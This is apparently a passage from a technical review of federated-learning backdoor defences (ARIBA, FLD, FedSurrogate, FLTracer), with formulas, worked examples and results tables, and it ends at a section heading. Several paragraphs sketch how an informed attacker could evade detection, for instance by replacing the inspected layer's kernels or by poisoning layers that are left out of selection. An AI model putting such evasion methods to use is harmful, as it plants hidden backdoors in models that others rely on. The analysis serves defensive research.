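ARIBA removed all five malicious clients in all three cases. Mi and colleagues attribute the remaining backdoor accuracy to the model's ordinary mistakes. This is plausible, since a model that gets 27% of normal test images wrong will sometimes pick the attacker's class by accident. However, their table does not include the backdoor accuracy of an unattacked model, which would have confirmed or ruled out this explanation. The backdoor accuracies are also imprecise because they were measured on only 30 images. A rate of 0.23 means seven images, which is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 41%. All experiments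 used the same random seed, so the results do not show how much outcomes vary between runs.

Mi and colleagues also report a confidence value, which they define as the number of marks on malicious clients' kernels divided by all $q \times m$ marks. The reported values are 0.79, 0.95 and 0.94, but the definition as printed cannot give a value above 0.5, because five malicious clients can hold at most $5m$ of the $10m$ marks. They probably divided by the number of malicious clients' kernels instead. If so, the server marked 79% to 95% of the malicious clients' kernels and only 12% to 13% of the honest clients' kernels.

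### How much the tenfold scaling helped

The scaling explains much of this gap. Let $u$ be a malicious client's update before scaling, and suppose that the honest updates are close to zero because the model has converged. Five clients send $10u$ and 45 send roughly nothing, so the average update is

$$\frac{5 \times 10u}{50} = u$$

After centring, the malicious clients are at $9u$ and the honest ones at $-u$, so the malicious clients' kernels lie nine times as far from the centre in every layer and at every position that the attack changes. They also inflate the covariance matrix, which shrinks all the distances, but this does less harm than it would in other methods because ARIBA only ranks the distances and applies no fixed threshold.

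A server can find updates like these without examining kernels. In Mi and colleagues' comparison, a check of each update's overall length also caught all three attacks. In FLTracer, Zhang and colleagues detect scaled updates by ranking the clients' values for each weight, without using the convolution anomaly scores. The main results therefore do not show that ARIBA finds anything simpler checks would miss.

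The case for ARIBA rests on two further tests, in which the attacker tried to be stealthy. In one of them, the attacker added a penalty to its training objective:

$$(1-\rho)\,\ell_{\text{backdoor}} + \rho\,\ell_{\text{anomaly}}$$

The first term rewards learning the attacker's data, and the second can penalise distance from the global model, which would help the malicious update pass a check on its length. Raising $\rho$, which puts more weight on stealth, lowered ARIBA's confidence, but the server still removed all malicious clients, and the backdoor became less accurate.

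In the other test, the attacker used a total scaling factor below 50. ARIBA removed all attackers at most settings but missed some when the factor was very small. Mi and colleagues say the backdoor was too weak to be a threat at such factors, for example 5 and 10. If the five attackers shared a total factor of 5 equally, each sent its update unscaled. The average would then move the global model only a tenth of the way to the backdoored one.

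That reply holds for an attacker who has a single round, but one who stays in the training can send unscaled updates round after round, as in the BadNets attack, and let the backdoor build up. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the backdoor attacks they studied took hold within about 30 rounds. An unscaled attack over many rounds would be the most informative test of ARIBA, because checking the length of the updates would be much less useful against it.

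### Excluding a fixed number of clients

The server always excludes $q$ clients, whatever their scores, a weakness ARIBA shares with Multi-Krum. With five malicious clients out of 50 and $q = 10$, the server excludes at least five of the 45 honest clients, a false positive rate of at least 11%. When nobody attacks, it excludes ten of the 50 honest clients, or 20%, in every round.

The excluded clients are likely to include some with unusual data, possibly in round after round. *FedDLAD*, which presents a later detection framework, calls this problem "benign exclusion" and lists it among the two main weaknesses of methods that divide clients into trusted and untrusted groups. Mi and colleagues tested its effect by varying $q$ and found that overestimating the number of attackers barely changed the model's accuracy.

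This is only partly reassuring, because the attack began when the model had nearly converged, and a few missing updates change little at that stage. Losing the same clients from the start of training could harm the model more. Mi and colleagues do not specify in their experimental settings how they divided the images among the clients, so it is unclear whether any clients in the test had unusual data.

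Underestimating the number of attackers is more dangerous. If 12 clients are malicious and the server excludes ten, at least two remain. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) object in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* that ARIBA assumes the server can estimate the fraction of anomalous filters in advance. Even if the server knows the overall share of malicious clients, the number it draws changes from round to round. If a tenth of a very large population is malicious and the server draws 50 clients at random, more than ten of them will be malicious in about 1% of rounds. If a fifth is malicious, that rises to about 42% of rounds.

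If the gap between attackers' and honest clients' scores is as wide as in Mi and colleagues' tests, a server could exclude only clients whose scores are many median absolute deviations above the median. It would then exclude few or no clients in a round without an attack. The server would still need a threshold, and the gap would be narrower with stealthier attackers or more varied honest clients.

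### Which layer to inspect

In the 2022 version, Mi and colleagues used the first convolutional layer as their example. In the revised version, they used a middle layer by default and compared it with other layers. Every layer they tried gave effective protection, but middle layers mostly gave the highest confidence. They suggest that a backdoor may affect the stages of a network differently, but they leave the question open.

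This is weak evidence about where a backdoor is located. Scaling multiplies the update by the same factor in every layer, so a scaled attack should be visible in all of them, as it was. The confidence also depends on how much the honest clients vary. A layer can separate clients well because honest kernels are very similar there, even if the backdoor changes another layer more. Zhang and colleagues' evidence for the deep layers comes from a different measure, so the two results are compatible.

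Inspecting a single layer also gives an informed attacker an obvious way to try to evade detection. Mi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the server's defences, but neither of their stealthy attackers exploits the choice of layer. An attacker who knew which layer the server inspects could hold that layer fixed while training the backdoor, then replace its kernels with those from a model trained honestly on the same client's data. Whether the backdoor would survive this is an open question, but if it did, ARIBA would have no unusual kernels to count. A server could choose the layer at random in each round, or it could inspect several layers, which would take more computation and require combining their scores.

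## FLD and FedSurrogate: comparing clients one whole layer at a time

Unlike ARIBA, two later methods cover the whole network, and both treat a layer's weights as one long vector instead of splitting them into kernels. *Mitigating Backdoors in Federated Learning with FLD* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) scores every layer of every client and excludes the clients that look abnormal in at least half of their layers. In each round of *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026), the server picks the five layers on which the clients differ most and groups the clients by those layers alone.

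Comparing clients one layer at a time limits how much the rest of the network can dilute a change, but unchanged weights in the same layer still dilute it. In a late ResNet-18 layer, a few hundred altered kernels are a tiny part of a vector with 2.36 million entries.

### How FLD scores a layer

FLD (Federated Layer Detection) computes a connectivity-based outlier factor (COF) for each client in each layer. The COF is about 1 for a client that is as close to its neighbours as they are to theirs, and higher for an isolated client. *Enhancing Effectiveness of Outlier Detections for Low Density Patterns* introduced the score in data mining in 2002, and *Capabilities of outlier detection schemes in large datasets, framework and methodologies* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2005) gives the full definition.

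To score client $p$, the server finds its $k$ nearest clients by straight-line distance. It then builds a chain that starts at $p$ and repeatedly adds whichever of those neighbours is closest to any client already in the chain. Each step adds a link of length $e_i$. The average chaining distance weights the early links most:

$$\text{ac}_k(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{2(k+1-i)}{k(k+1)}\, e_i$$

The COF divides this by the average of the same quantity over the $k$ neighbours, a set written $N_k(p)$:

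$$\text{COF}_k(p) = \frac{\text{ac}_k(p)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \text{ac}_k(o)}$$

Suppose a layer has only one weight, and clients A to E change it by 0, 2, 3, 5 and 12 thousandths. With $k = 2$, the first link counts two thirds and the second one third. E's nearest neighbours are D and C, and its chain runs from E to D (7) and from D to C (2), so its average chaining distance is 5.33. The average chaining distances of D and C are 1.67 and 1.33, which average 1.5, so E's COF is 5.33 / 1.5 = 3.56.

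The server then takes the median of the layer's scores and flags every client whose score is at least three median absolute deviations (MADs) above or below it. Here the median is 1.25 and the MAD is 0.36, so the server flags only E. After checking every layer, it excludes clients flagged in at least half of the layers and averages the rest.

The choice of $k$ matters when attackers collude. The table adds a sixth client, F, which works with E and changes the weight by 13.

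| Client | Change | COF without F, $k=2$ | COF with F, $k=2$ | COF with F, $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.07 |
| B | 2 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| C | 3 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| D | 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.07 |
| E | 12 | 3.56 | 1.29 | 1.50 |
| F | 13 | – | 1.29 | 1.50 |
| Flagged | | E | B and C | E and F |

At $k = 2$, E and F are each other's nearest neighbour, which shortens their first links and raises the averages that their scores are divided by. Their scores are then so close to the median that the MAD shrinks to 0.04, and the server flags B and C, the two most typical clients, for scoring too low. At $k = 3$ it flags E and F, but only just. Tang and colleagues likewise give an example of a group of outliers that a score can identify only if $k$ is larger than the group.

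Lin and colleagues do not state $k$, the number of neighbours COF uses. They reject some other outlier detectors for needing this number in advance, but COF needs it too. Goldstein and Uchida (2016), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Multivariate Data*, suggest a $k$ between 10 and 50 for nearest-neighbour methods. FLD's image tests had ten clients per round, so $k$ could not exceed 9, and at 9 each client's neighbourhood contains all the others.

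The threshold for a single layer is fairly low. Lin and colleagues leave out the factor 1.4826 that Zhang and colleagues use, so three MADs correspond to about two standard deviations, and about 4% of normally distributed honest scores would exceed the threshold. An honest client would almost never be flagged in half the layers by chance, but one with unusual data may stand out in many layers at once.

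### Why density rather than distance

Suppose that, in some layer, one group of honest clients has similar data and lies 1 unit apart, while another has varied data and lies 5 units apart. A malicious client lies 4 units from the first group. A rule that flags every client beyond a fixed distance from its nearest neighbour would have to flag the whole second group to catch the malicious client. A relative score avoids this by comparing a client's distance from its neighbours with their distances from each other. The malicious client is four times as far from its neighbours as they are from each other, while clients in the second group are no more isolated than their neighbours. Tang and colleagues prove that no single setting of a fixed-distance rule works for a similar arrangement of points.

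The drawback is that an honest client 4 units from the first group would get the same score as the malicious one. *CFOF* (2019) describes density-based scores as measures of local outliers and distance-based scores as measures of global ones. Goldstein and Uchida found that the best-known density-based score, the local outlier factor (LOF), raises many false alarms when the user isn't looking for local outliers. COF is also a ratio between a point and its neighbours, so it probably raises false alarms in the same situation.

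COF improves on LOF when the normal points form a thin pattern such as a line. Tang and colleagues placed 91 normal points on two lines and added nine outliers. At every $k$ from 1 to 99, LOF ranked at least one normal point above an outlier. With $k = 13$, COF gave every outlier a score of at least 1.076 and every normal point a score of at most 1. *A feature-based framework for detecting technical outliers in water-quality data* (2019) says that LOF can miss small clusters of outliers if $k$ is badly chosen and presents COF as a response, but the example with E and F shows that COF can miss them too.

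These points lie in a plane, but ten clients in a space with millions of dimensions are unlikely to form a line. If the differences between honest clients are mostly at right angles, all pairs of clients are about equally far apart. The links in the chain then have similar lengths, and COF adds little to a plain comparison of distances. Lin and colleagues say that COF is less sensitive to the number of dimensions than distance-based methods, but they do not test this claim separately.

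### FLD's results

Lin and colleagues tested FLD on three image datasets and on word prediction with Reddit posts. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST, a lightweight ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, a full ResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes of small photographs) and a recurrent network for Reddit. In the image tests, ten clients took part in each round, of which two were malicious in the main attack and four in DBA.

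The main attack, constrain-and-scale, adds a stealth penalty to the training objective, as in one of the ARIBA tests. Lin and colleagues mostly ran it over many rounds without enlarging the updates, a kind of test that ARIBA lacks. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, where accuracy without an attack was 89.60%.

| Attack | Attack success rate, no defence | Attack success rate, FLD | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, FLD |
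|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale | 96.70% | 0.00% | 88.04% | 88.97% |
| DBA | 97.27% | 0.60% | 85.55% | 86.42% |
| Edge-Case (poisons rare kinds of image) | 76.02% | 7.14% | 88.79% | 88.11% |
| Little Is Enough (stays within the honest clients' spread) | 91.02% | 0.00% | 87.79% | 89.03% |
| PGD (stays near the global model) | 91.54% | 0.00% | 87.50% | 89.01% |
| Neurotoxin (alters weights that honest clients rarely change) | 86.42% | 0.00% | 88.56% | 89.08% |

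FLD also reduced constrain-and-scale to 0.00% on the other three datasets. FLAME did nearly as well, with 0.00% on those three and 7.02% on CIFAR-10, so FLD's advantage comes mainly from CIFAR-10. When a single attacker enlarged its update to plant the backdoor in one round, several older methods also stopped the attack, including a trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values of each weight before averaging.

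The repeated 0.00% on CIFAR-10 is odd, because a clean classifier that gets 11% of images wrong should put about 1% of all images in the attacker's class by accident. The sets of triggered images may have been small, which would make the zeros less precise than they look.

More importantly, Lin and colleagues report no TPR or FPR. Their results show that the backdoors failed, but the server may have excluded many honest clients. The CIFAR-10 data was also fairly evenly spread, with $d = 0.9$, whereas Zhang and colleagues mostly used 0.5. In a separate test, Lin and colleagues varied $d$ from 0.1 to 100 and say that FLD identified the malicious clients at both extremes.

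Another experiment removed FLD's layer scores and applied COF once to each client's whole model. As the share of poisoned data grew, the backdoor's success rate first rose and then fell, because moderate poisoning was strong enough to work but too weak for the whole-model score to detect. This is direct evidence that scoring each layer separately helps.

### The convergence proof

Lin and colleagues also claim to prove that training with FLD converges to the best possible model, whether or not the clients' data are alike. The proof assumes that every client's loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl and has exactly one minimum. Deep networks do not meet this condition, because swapping two filters in a layer, along with the weights that read their outputs, changes the weights but not the loss, so a minimum normally has many copies. If the loss were convex,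 the average of two models could never have a loss above the average of their two losses. When McMahan and colleagues averaged digit-recognition models trained from different starting points, the loss could be much higher than that.

The proof also fails for strongly convex losses. Let $Z_t$ be the expected squared distance between the global model and the best model in round $t$. Lin and colleagues derive

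$$Z_{t+1} \le (1 - \eta_t \mu) Z_t + \eta_t A$$

where $\eta_t$ is a learning rate that shrinks over time, $\mu > 0$ measures how strongly the loss curves, and $A$ is a constant that depends on the size of the gradients and weights and on how much the clients' data differ. If $Z_t = A/\mu$, the right-hand side is again $A/\mu$. The bound therefore levels off at $A/\mu$ and never reaches zero, even if all clients have the same data. Lin and colleagues arrive at zero because one step divides by $t + \epsilon$ (the round number plus a constant) where the correct divisor is $(t+\epsilon)^{3/2}$.

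The argument doesn't use the COF or the MAD rule, and it assumes that the accepted clients are honest. Even a correct version would not rule out backdoors, since a model can converge and still contain one.

### Encrypted updates

Lin and colleagues also propose a way to compare clients without showing the server their updates. It uses the Paillier cryptosystem, which makes it possible to add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Clients send encrypted weights to the server, and a separate cloud platform holds the key. The server adds a random number $r_j$ to the $j$-th weight of every client, using the same $r_j$ for all of them, and passes the results on. The platform decrypts these masked weights, computes the COF scores and returns them. The random numbers cancel in every distance:

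$$(w_{xj} + r_j) - (w_{yj} + r_j) = w_{xj} - w_{yj}$$

The server therefore gets exactly the same scores as it would from unencrypted weights. This would not work with cosine similarity between masked weights, because the mask preserves straight-line distances but changes angles.

The encrypted version offers limited privacy because the platform learns every difference between clients' weights. If it obtains one client's weights, for instance by colluding with that client, it can work out everyone else's. Privacy also depends on the platform not colluding with the server. Lin and colleagues report no experiment with the encrypted version, so its overhead for a network with 11 million weights is unknown.

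### How FedSurrogate selects layers

For each layer $\ell$, FedSurrogate's server compares the clients' updates $\Delta_i^\ell$ in pairs and averages their cosine distances (1 minus the cosine similarity) over all $N$ clients:

$$d_\ell = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \cos(\Delta_i^\ell, \Delta_j^\ell)\right)$$

It divides each $d_\ell$ by the median over all layers, so a value of 1.2 means 20% more disagreement than in the median layer. Abacha and colleagues define a rule that keeps the layers with values above 1 plus a multiple of the MAD. In their experiments, however, they keep the five layers with the highest values, so the server always selects five layers, even when nobody attacks.

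The server joins each client's updates for these five layers into one vector and groups the clients by the cosine distance between their vectors. It does this with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves out isolated points. The largest group, which must contain more than half of the clients, becomes the trusted set, and the rest become suspects. Abacha and colleagues acknowledge that this step alone wrongly flags many honest clients when their data differ.

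### Rescue and replacement

The second stage reviews both groups, using a fixed set of middle and late layers so that scores are comparable between rounds. The server computes each client's alignment score:

$$s_j = \cos(w_j - w^*,\; g^*)$$

Here $w_j$ is the client's weights in those layers, $w^*$ the average weights of all clients, and $g^*$ their average update. The server rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, then averages each client's scores over the rounds. It moves trusted clients with exceptionally high averages to the suspects. It also moves suspects to the trusted group if their average is no higher than 0.4 or the suspects' median, whichever is lower, so it normally clears at most about half of them.

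The paper contradicts itself about this score. It describes honest clients as scoring high and malicious clients as scoring low, but its rules demote high scorers and rescue low scorers. The global model cancels out, as in ARIBA, so $w_j - w^*$ equals the client's update minus the average update. A client that moves further than average in the common direction therefore scores high, so the rules make sense if malicious updates are longer than honest ones.

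In the experiments, malicious clients trained for five passes over their data in each round and honest clients for two. If the extra passes double an update's length in the common direction from 1 to 2, the average length with four malicious clients among 20 is 1.2. The malicious updates are then 0.8 above the average and the honest ones 0.2 below it. The second stage may therefore partly detect extra training, which an attacker could avoid by training for only two passes.

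In the third stage, the server repairs the remaining suspects' models instead of discarding them. It replaces the five selected layers with those of the most similar trusted client and keeps the rest. The repaired model has a weight of 0.3 in the average, compared with 0.7 for a rescued client and 1 for a trusted one. If all four malicious clients reach this stage and the server trusts the other 16, the malicious clients carry 7% of the total weight instead of 20%. Repair preserves part of an honest client's contribution when the server flags it by mistake, but any part of a backdoor outside the five layers also stays in the average at reduced strength.

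### FedSurrogate's results

Abacha and colleagues used 20 clients, four of them malicious, and every client took part in each of the 100 rounds. The malicious clients poisoned 30% of their data. The data was non-IID with $d = 0.5$. They trained a small network with two convolutional layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each cell gives the TPR, FPR and attack success rate.

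| Dataset | Patch trigger | DBA | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% / 1.1% / 0.09% | 100% / 1.1% / 0.08% | 99.5% / 1.2% / 0.11% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% / 1.1% / 0.17% | 99.8% / 1.2% / 0.18% | 100% / 1.2% / 0.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.8% / 9.1% / 1.59% | 99.5% / 5.2% / 1.66% | 99.0% / 8.3% / 2.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.3% / 5.9% / 0.24% | 99.8% / 2.3% / 0.18% | 98.8% / 7.9% / 0.31% |

An FPR of 9.1% means the server wrongly flags one or two of the 16 honest clients per round. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.65%, compared with 90.05% without a defence and 83.30% with FLAME, which flagged about 32% of honest clients.

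Abacha and colleagues claim that their method has the lowest FPR for every combination of dataset and attack, but their table shows exceptions. For example, FoolsGold, an older method that gives less weight to clients whose updates are very similar, had a TPR of 99.8% and an FPR of 1.0% against Neurotoxin on CIFAR-100.

The attacks in these tests were probably easier to detect than those in Zhang and colleagues' tests. FLAME caught at least 99.8% of malicious clients on both CIFAR datasets in these tests but only about half in Zhang and colleagues', although most tests in both sets used the same $d$. The extra training passes are one possible reason. FedSurrogate also depends on a clear majority of honest clients. With the patch trigger on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate stayed below 1.6% with up to 35% malicious clients, then rose to 15.32% at 40% and 74.94% at 45%.

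### A backdoor in only a few layers

FLD's counting rule is poorly suited to detecting an attack confined to a few layers. If a network has 20 layers and the attacker changes four of them, the malicious client gets four flags, however extreme the changes are. The server would exclude it only if it got six more flags by chance. Lin and colleagues did not test any attacks restricted to chosen layers, so their results do not show this weakness.

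Selecting layers is the better approach to such an attack if the server selects the right ones. Abacha and colleagues tested an attack that poisons only the layers its backdoor needs. FedSurrogate caught 95.5% of the malicious clients on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on CIFAR-100, but its FPR on CIFAR-10 rose to 16.4%. They also designed an attack that changes four layers of ResNet-18, chosen because the backdoored and honest versions were most alike there. FedSurrogate caught at least 99.8% of those clients. They do not report either attack's success rate without a defence, and they say that disguising the second attack weakens it. The low success rates under FedSurrogate (at most 2.54%) are therefore less informative than the detection rates.

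An informed attacker could still poison layers on which honest clients agree closely, so that those layers stay out of the top five even after the attack. The clustering would then leave out the poisoned layers, and only the second stage, which uses its own fixed set of layers, could catch the malicious clients.

### Attack or merely different data?

High disagreement in a layer is weak evidence of an attack. Suppose again that each honest update has a shared part and a private part of equal length, all at right angles to one another, but within one layer. The average cosine distance is 0.50. If four of 20 clients add a common malicious change as long as the shared part, the average rises only to 0.526, because 120 of the 190 pairs involve two honest clients and the malicious clients' updates resemble each other. In another layer, where the honest clients' private parts have 1.5 times the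 squared length of the shared part, the average is 0.60 without any attack, so the server would rank this harmless layer above the poisoned one.

FLD also has trouble judging individual clients, because an honest client with rare data can look more isolated than the attacker within a layer, just as it can in the whole update.

When Abacha and colleagues lowered the rescue threshold from 0.4 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, so that the server rescued fewer suspects, the FPR was 24.7%. At least that share of honest clients had therefore come under suspicion before the rescue step. At 0.4 the FPR was 3.7% in that test, although the main results for CIFAR-10 range from 5.2% to 9.1%. FedSurrogate reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 0.94 percentage points with IID data and 2.40 with non-IID data.

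Averaging over rounds is expected to separate persistent attackers from honest clients that look unusual only briefly. But a client's data usually stay much the same during training, so an honest client with rare data can look unusual in every round. A run without attackers would help show what the layer selection responds to. If the server still chose the same five layers, differences in the clients' data would be enough to explain the choice.

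## FLTracer: scoring every kernel in every layer

Like FLD, FLTracer covers the whole network. The server gives each kernel in each convolutional layer its own anomaly score, so unchanged weights elsewhere in the layer cannot dilute a change in one kernel. It then checks, layer by layer, whether the pattern of a client's scores resembles a typical client's.

The kernel scores are one of four features that Zhang and colleagues extract from each update. The others are the signs of the update's values, the rank of each value among the clients, and the weights and biases of the classification layer. For each of these three, the server uses PCA to reduce each client's feature to a single number, then looks for outliers with the MAD rule. These three features mainly catch clients that enlarge or flip their updates, or that train on false labels to make the whole model worse. The kernel scores are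 meant to catch backdoors that arise through training, as in BadNets, DBA and Blind, as well as the feature replacement attack. The server excludes a client if any of the four features marks it as malicious.

### From kernels to scores

The server works through the network one kernel position at a time, where a position is one combination of layer, input channel and output channel. At each position it takes four steps:

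1. It collects the kernel at that position from all $n$ clients. For a 3 by 3 kernel, this gives $n$ points with nine coordinates each.
2. It reduces the nine coordinates to two with PCA.
3. It computes each client's Mahalanobis distance from the average of the $n$ points.
4. It normalises the distances, which gives each client one anomaly score for that kernel.

A client's scores for one layer form a vector with one entry per kernel. The vectors for all layers form the client's convolution anomaly matrix, though it is not strictly a matrix because the vectors differ in length. In ResNet-18, the main convolutional layers have about 1.22 million kernels, so the server repeats the four steps that many times per round. ResNet-18 usually also has a few shortcut layers whose kernels each have a single weight. PCA cannot produce two components from one number, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain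 how they score these kernels.

The PCA step is necessary because ten clients with nine coordinates each would normally all have the same Mahalanobis distance. With two coordinates the distances can differ, but the server discards up to seven other directions, and the attacker's change may lie in one of those. Three clients with two coordinates each would still all have a distance of 1.15 unless their points lay on a line. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with three clients, who would therefore all get the same score at nearly every position, but their tests used at least ten clients per round.

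Here is the calculation for one position with five clients. PCA has already reduced each client's kernel to two components, in thousandths.

| Client | First component | Second component | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 1.79 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 1.10 |
| D | −1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| E | −1 | −1 | 1.10 |

PCA components are uncorrelated, so the server can divide each squared component by that component's variance, add the two results and take the square root. The variances are 5 and 1, so the distance is $\sqrt{16/5 + 0/1} = 1.79$ for A and $\sqrt{1/5 + 1/1} = 1.10$ for each of the others.

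Now suppose that A's change is ten times as large, so that the first components are 40 for A and −10 for the others. The variance rises from 5 to 500, and all five distances stay exactly the same. In fact, the squared distances at a position always have the same total. With $p$ components,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i^2 = \operatorname{tr}\!\left(S^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^{\top}\right) = (n-1)\,p$$

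where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With ten clients and two components the total is 18, or 1.8 per client on average. A kernel that the attacker changed drastically has the same total as one in which ten honest clients differ by almost nothing. The scores therefore measure how unevenly the clients share the variation at a position, and contain no information about how large that variation is.

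Zhang and colleagues do not define the normalisation in the last step, although it could affect the results. For example, if the server rescaled the distances at each position to run from 0 to 1, A would score 1 and the other clients 0. The most distant client at each position would always score 1, even if it were only slightly more distant than the next.

### What comparing the same position gains

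Unlike ARIBA, FLTracer compares each kernel with the spread of the clients' kernels at the same position. Suppose one weight has a standard deviation of 0.001 across nine honest clients. A tenth, malicious client whose value is 0.01 above their average has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.73 on that weight alone, close to the maximum of 2.85 for ten clients. If the honest standard deviation is 0.02 instead, the same difference gives a distance of 0.47, less than a typical client's.

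Comparing the same position should therefore help against an attack such as Neurotoxin, which targets weights that honest clients rarely change, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that attack.

However, each comparison uses only ten points, whereas ARIBA pools hundreds of thousands. One or two clients can therefore distort the spread that the server uses to score them.

### Task similarity

Honest clients all train for the same task, so Zhang and colleagues expect these clients' kernels to share a common pattern. A malicious client trains for the normal task and the backdoor at once, which should disturb the pattern. Zhang and colleagues measure this disturbance with task similarity (TSim).

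For each kernel in a layer, the server takes the median of all clients' scores. The medians form a vector $A_p$, which represents the typical client. The server then compares it with the vector $A_i$ of client $i$:

$$\text{TSim}(A_p, A_i) = \frac{(A_p - \overline{A_p}) \cdot (A_i - \overline{A_i})}{\|A_p - \overline{A_p}\|\,\|A_i - \overline{A_i}\|}$$

A bar denotes the average over the layer's kernels. Zhang and colleagues call this an adjusted cosine similarity, but the formula is ordinary correlation.

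Take a layer with four kernels and median scores (0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.5). Their average is 0.35, so the deviations are (−0.15, 0.05, −0.05, 0.15). Client one has scores of (0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.7), with an average of 0.475 and deviations of (−0.175, 0.025, −0.075, 0.225). Its similarity is

$$\frac{0.065}{\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.0875}} = 0.98$$

Client two has scores of (0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2), with an average of 0.4 and deviations of (0.2, −0.1, 0.1, −0.2), so its similarity is

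$$\frac{-0.07}{\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.1}} = -0.99$$

Client one scores above the median on every kernel, and its average is higher than client two's, but only client two looks abnormal. Zhang and colleagues chose TSim to reduce the effect of differences in the clients' data. However, an attack that raised every score in a layer by the same amount would also leave TSim unchanged. FLTracer's other measure, domain distance (DDist), could still detect the attack because it tracks how a client's average score changes over time.

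Zhang and colleagues do not explain why a malicious client's pattern should be the opposite of the typical one instead of merely unrelated to it. The reason may be that the squared distances have a fixed total. If one of ten clients changes a kernel far more than honest training would, its squared distance there approaches 8.1, and the other nine share the remaining 9.9, an average of 1.1 each. In a kernel that it does not tamper with, all ten clients average 1.8, though the normalisation could change these figures. The malicious client's scores are therefore highest where the typical client's are lowest, which produces a negative correlation. The same happens to an honest client whose data changes certain kernels in a way that no other client's data does.

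### Three rules for abnormal clients

Once the server has a client's TSim for every layer, it applies three rules:

- If TSim in any layer is at or below a threshold near −1, the client is malicious. In the code that Zhang and colleagues published, the default threshold is −0.9.
- If no layer has a positive TSim, the client is a candidate.
- If TSim falls from the shallow layers to the deep ones, the client is also a candidate.

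The server excludes a candidate only if its scores have also changed abnormally from its own past scores. Unlike ARIBA, FLTracer doesn't require the server to guess how many clients are malicious or to exclude anyone in a round without an attack.

The table applies the rules to five clients with a four-layer network, using a threshold of −0.9.

| Client | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Result |
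|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.95 | Malicious: layer 4 is near −1 |
| Q | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 | Candidate: no positive layer |
| R | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Candidate: falls with depth |
| S | −0.60 | −0.50 | −0.70 | 0.10 | Passes |
| T | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Passes |

The results for R and S are hard to justify. R resembles the typical client more closely than S does in every layer, yet R becomes a candidate and S passes. S passes because one slightly positive layer is enough to satisfy the rule about positive layers, and because its last value is higher than its first. An attacker who knows the rules could aim for a profile like S's.

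The description of the depth rule is also ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues refer to the slope of the line connecting the first layer's value to the last layer's. Taken literally, this ignores the layers in between. For the values 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, the line from first to last slopes down, but a line fitted to all six values slopes up, so the client would be a candidate under only one of these readings.

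FLTracer gives contradictory advice on the threshold. It recommends a smaller value for stronger protection against backdoors, but also correctly states that a smaller value flags fewer malicious clients. This matters little in practice, because the choice of threshold changed the detection rates by at most 2% in the paper's test.

Zhang and colleagues also use TSim to locate a backdoor within the network. They write that a large TSim in a layer points to a backdoor there, but they must mean a low one, since they treat lower values as more anomalous everywhere else.

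### Why honest clients can trigger the depth rule

The depth rule relies on a drop in similarity that Zhang and colleagues saw in backdoored models. They attribute this drop to the structural content of deep layers. Some honest clients with very unusual data showed the same drop.

Studies of federated training without attackers help explain why. They compare models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models represent the same inputs at a given layer. (The "kernel" in this name is a table of similarities between inputs, not a convolution kernel.) In *PLayer-FL* (2025), clients with non-IID data had similar early layers after one pass of training, but their later layers were increasingly different. *Internal Cross-layer Gradients for Extending Homogeneity to Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* (2023) found lower similarity in deeper layers for both residual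 networks and transformers on CIFAR-10.

Local models can differ from the global model even without unusual data. In *Compare Where It Matters* (2021), ten clients trained a small convolutional network for 20 rounds on IID CIFAR-10 data. The early layers of the local and global models became similar, but the late layers did not. In *GC-Fed* (2025), the layers of local models were less similar to those of the global model with non-IID data than with IID data.

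These results are compatible with the rise in TSim that Zhang and colleagues saw in most normal models, because Mahalanobis distance is scaled by the spread among clients. If ten honest clients all drift apart equally in a deep layer, the spread at each position also grows, so their Mahalanobis distances stay about the same. A client's pattern becomes abnormal only if that client drifts further than the others or in a direction they don't.

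Clients with rare classes are likely to do this. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) traced the parts of a CIFAR-10 network that each client uses to recognise a class, known as circuits. It measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the size of their shared part by the size of both combined. The overlap between clients was about 0.80 with IID data and about 0.45 at $d = 0.05$. Data at $d = 0.05$ is split much more unevenly than at $d = 0.5$, the setting in most of Zhang and colleagues' tests.

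An honest client that is the only one with pictures of a certain class may therefore change deep kernels that no other client changes, much as a lone attacker does when it trains a backdoor. Kernel scores from a single round may not be enough to distinguish the two. The circuit study also suggests comparing each client with its own earlier rounds, because each client's circuits barely changed from one round to the next, with an overlap of about 0.85 to 0.92 whether the data was IID or highly uneven. This comparison could separate an honest client with rare data, which is unusual in a consistent way, from a client that starts an attack mid-training and changes suddenly.

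### A limit when several clients make the same change

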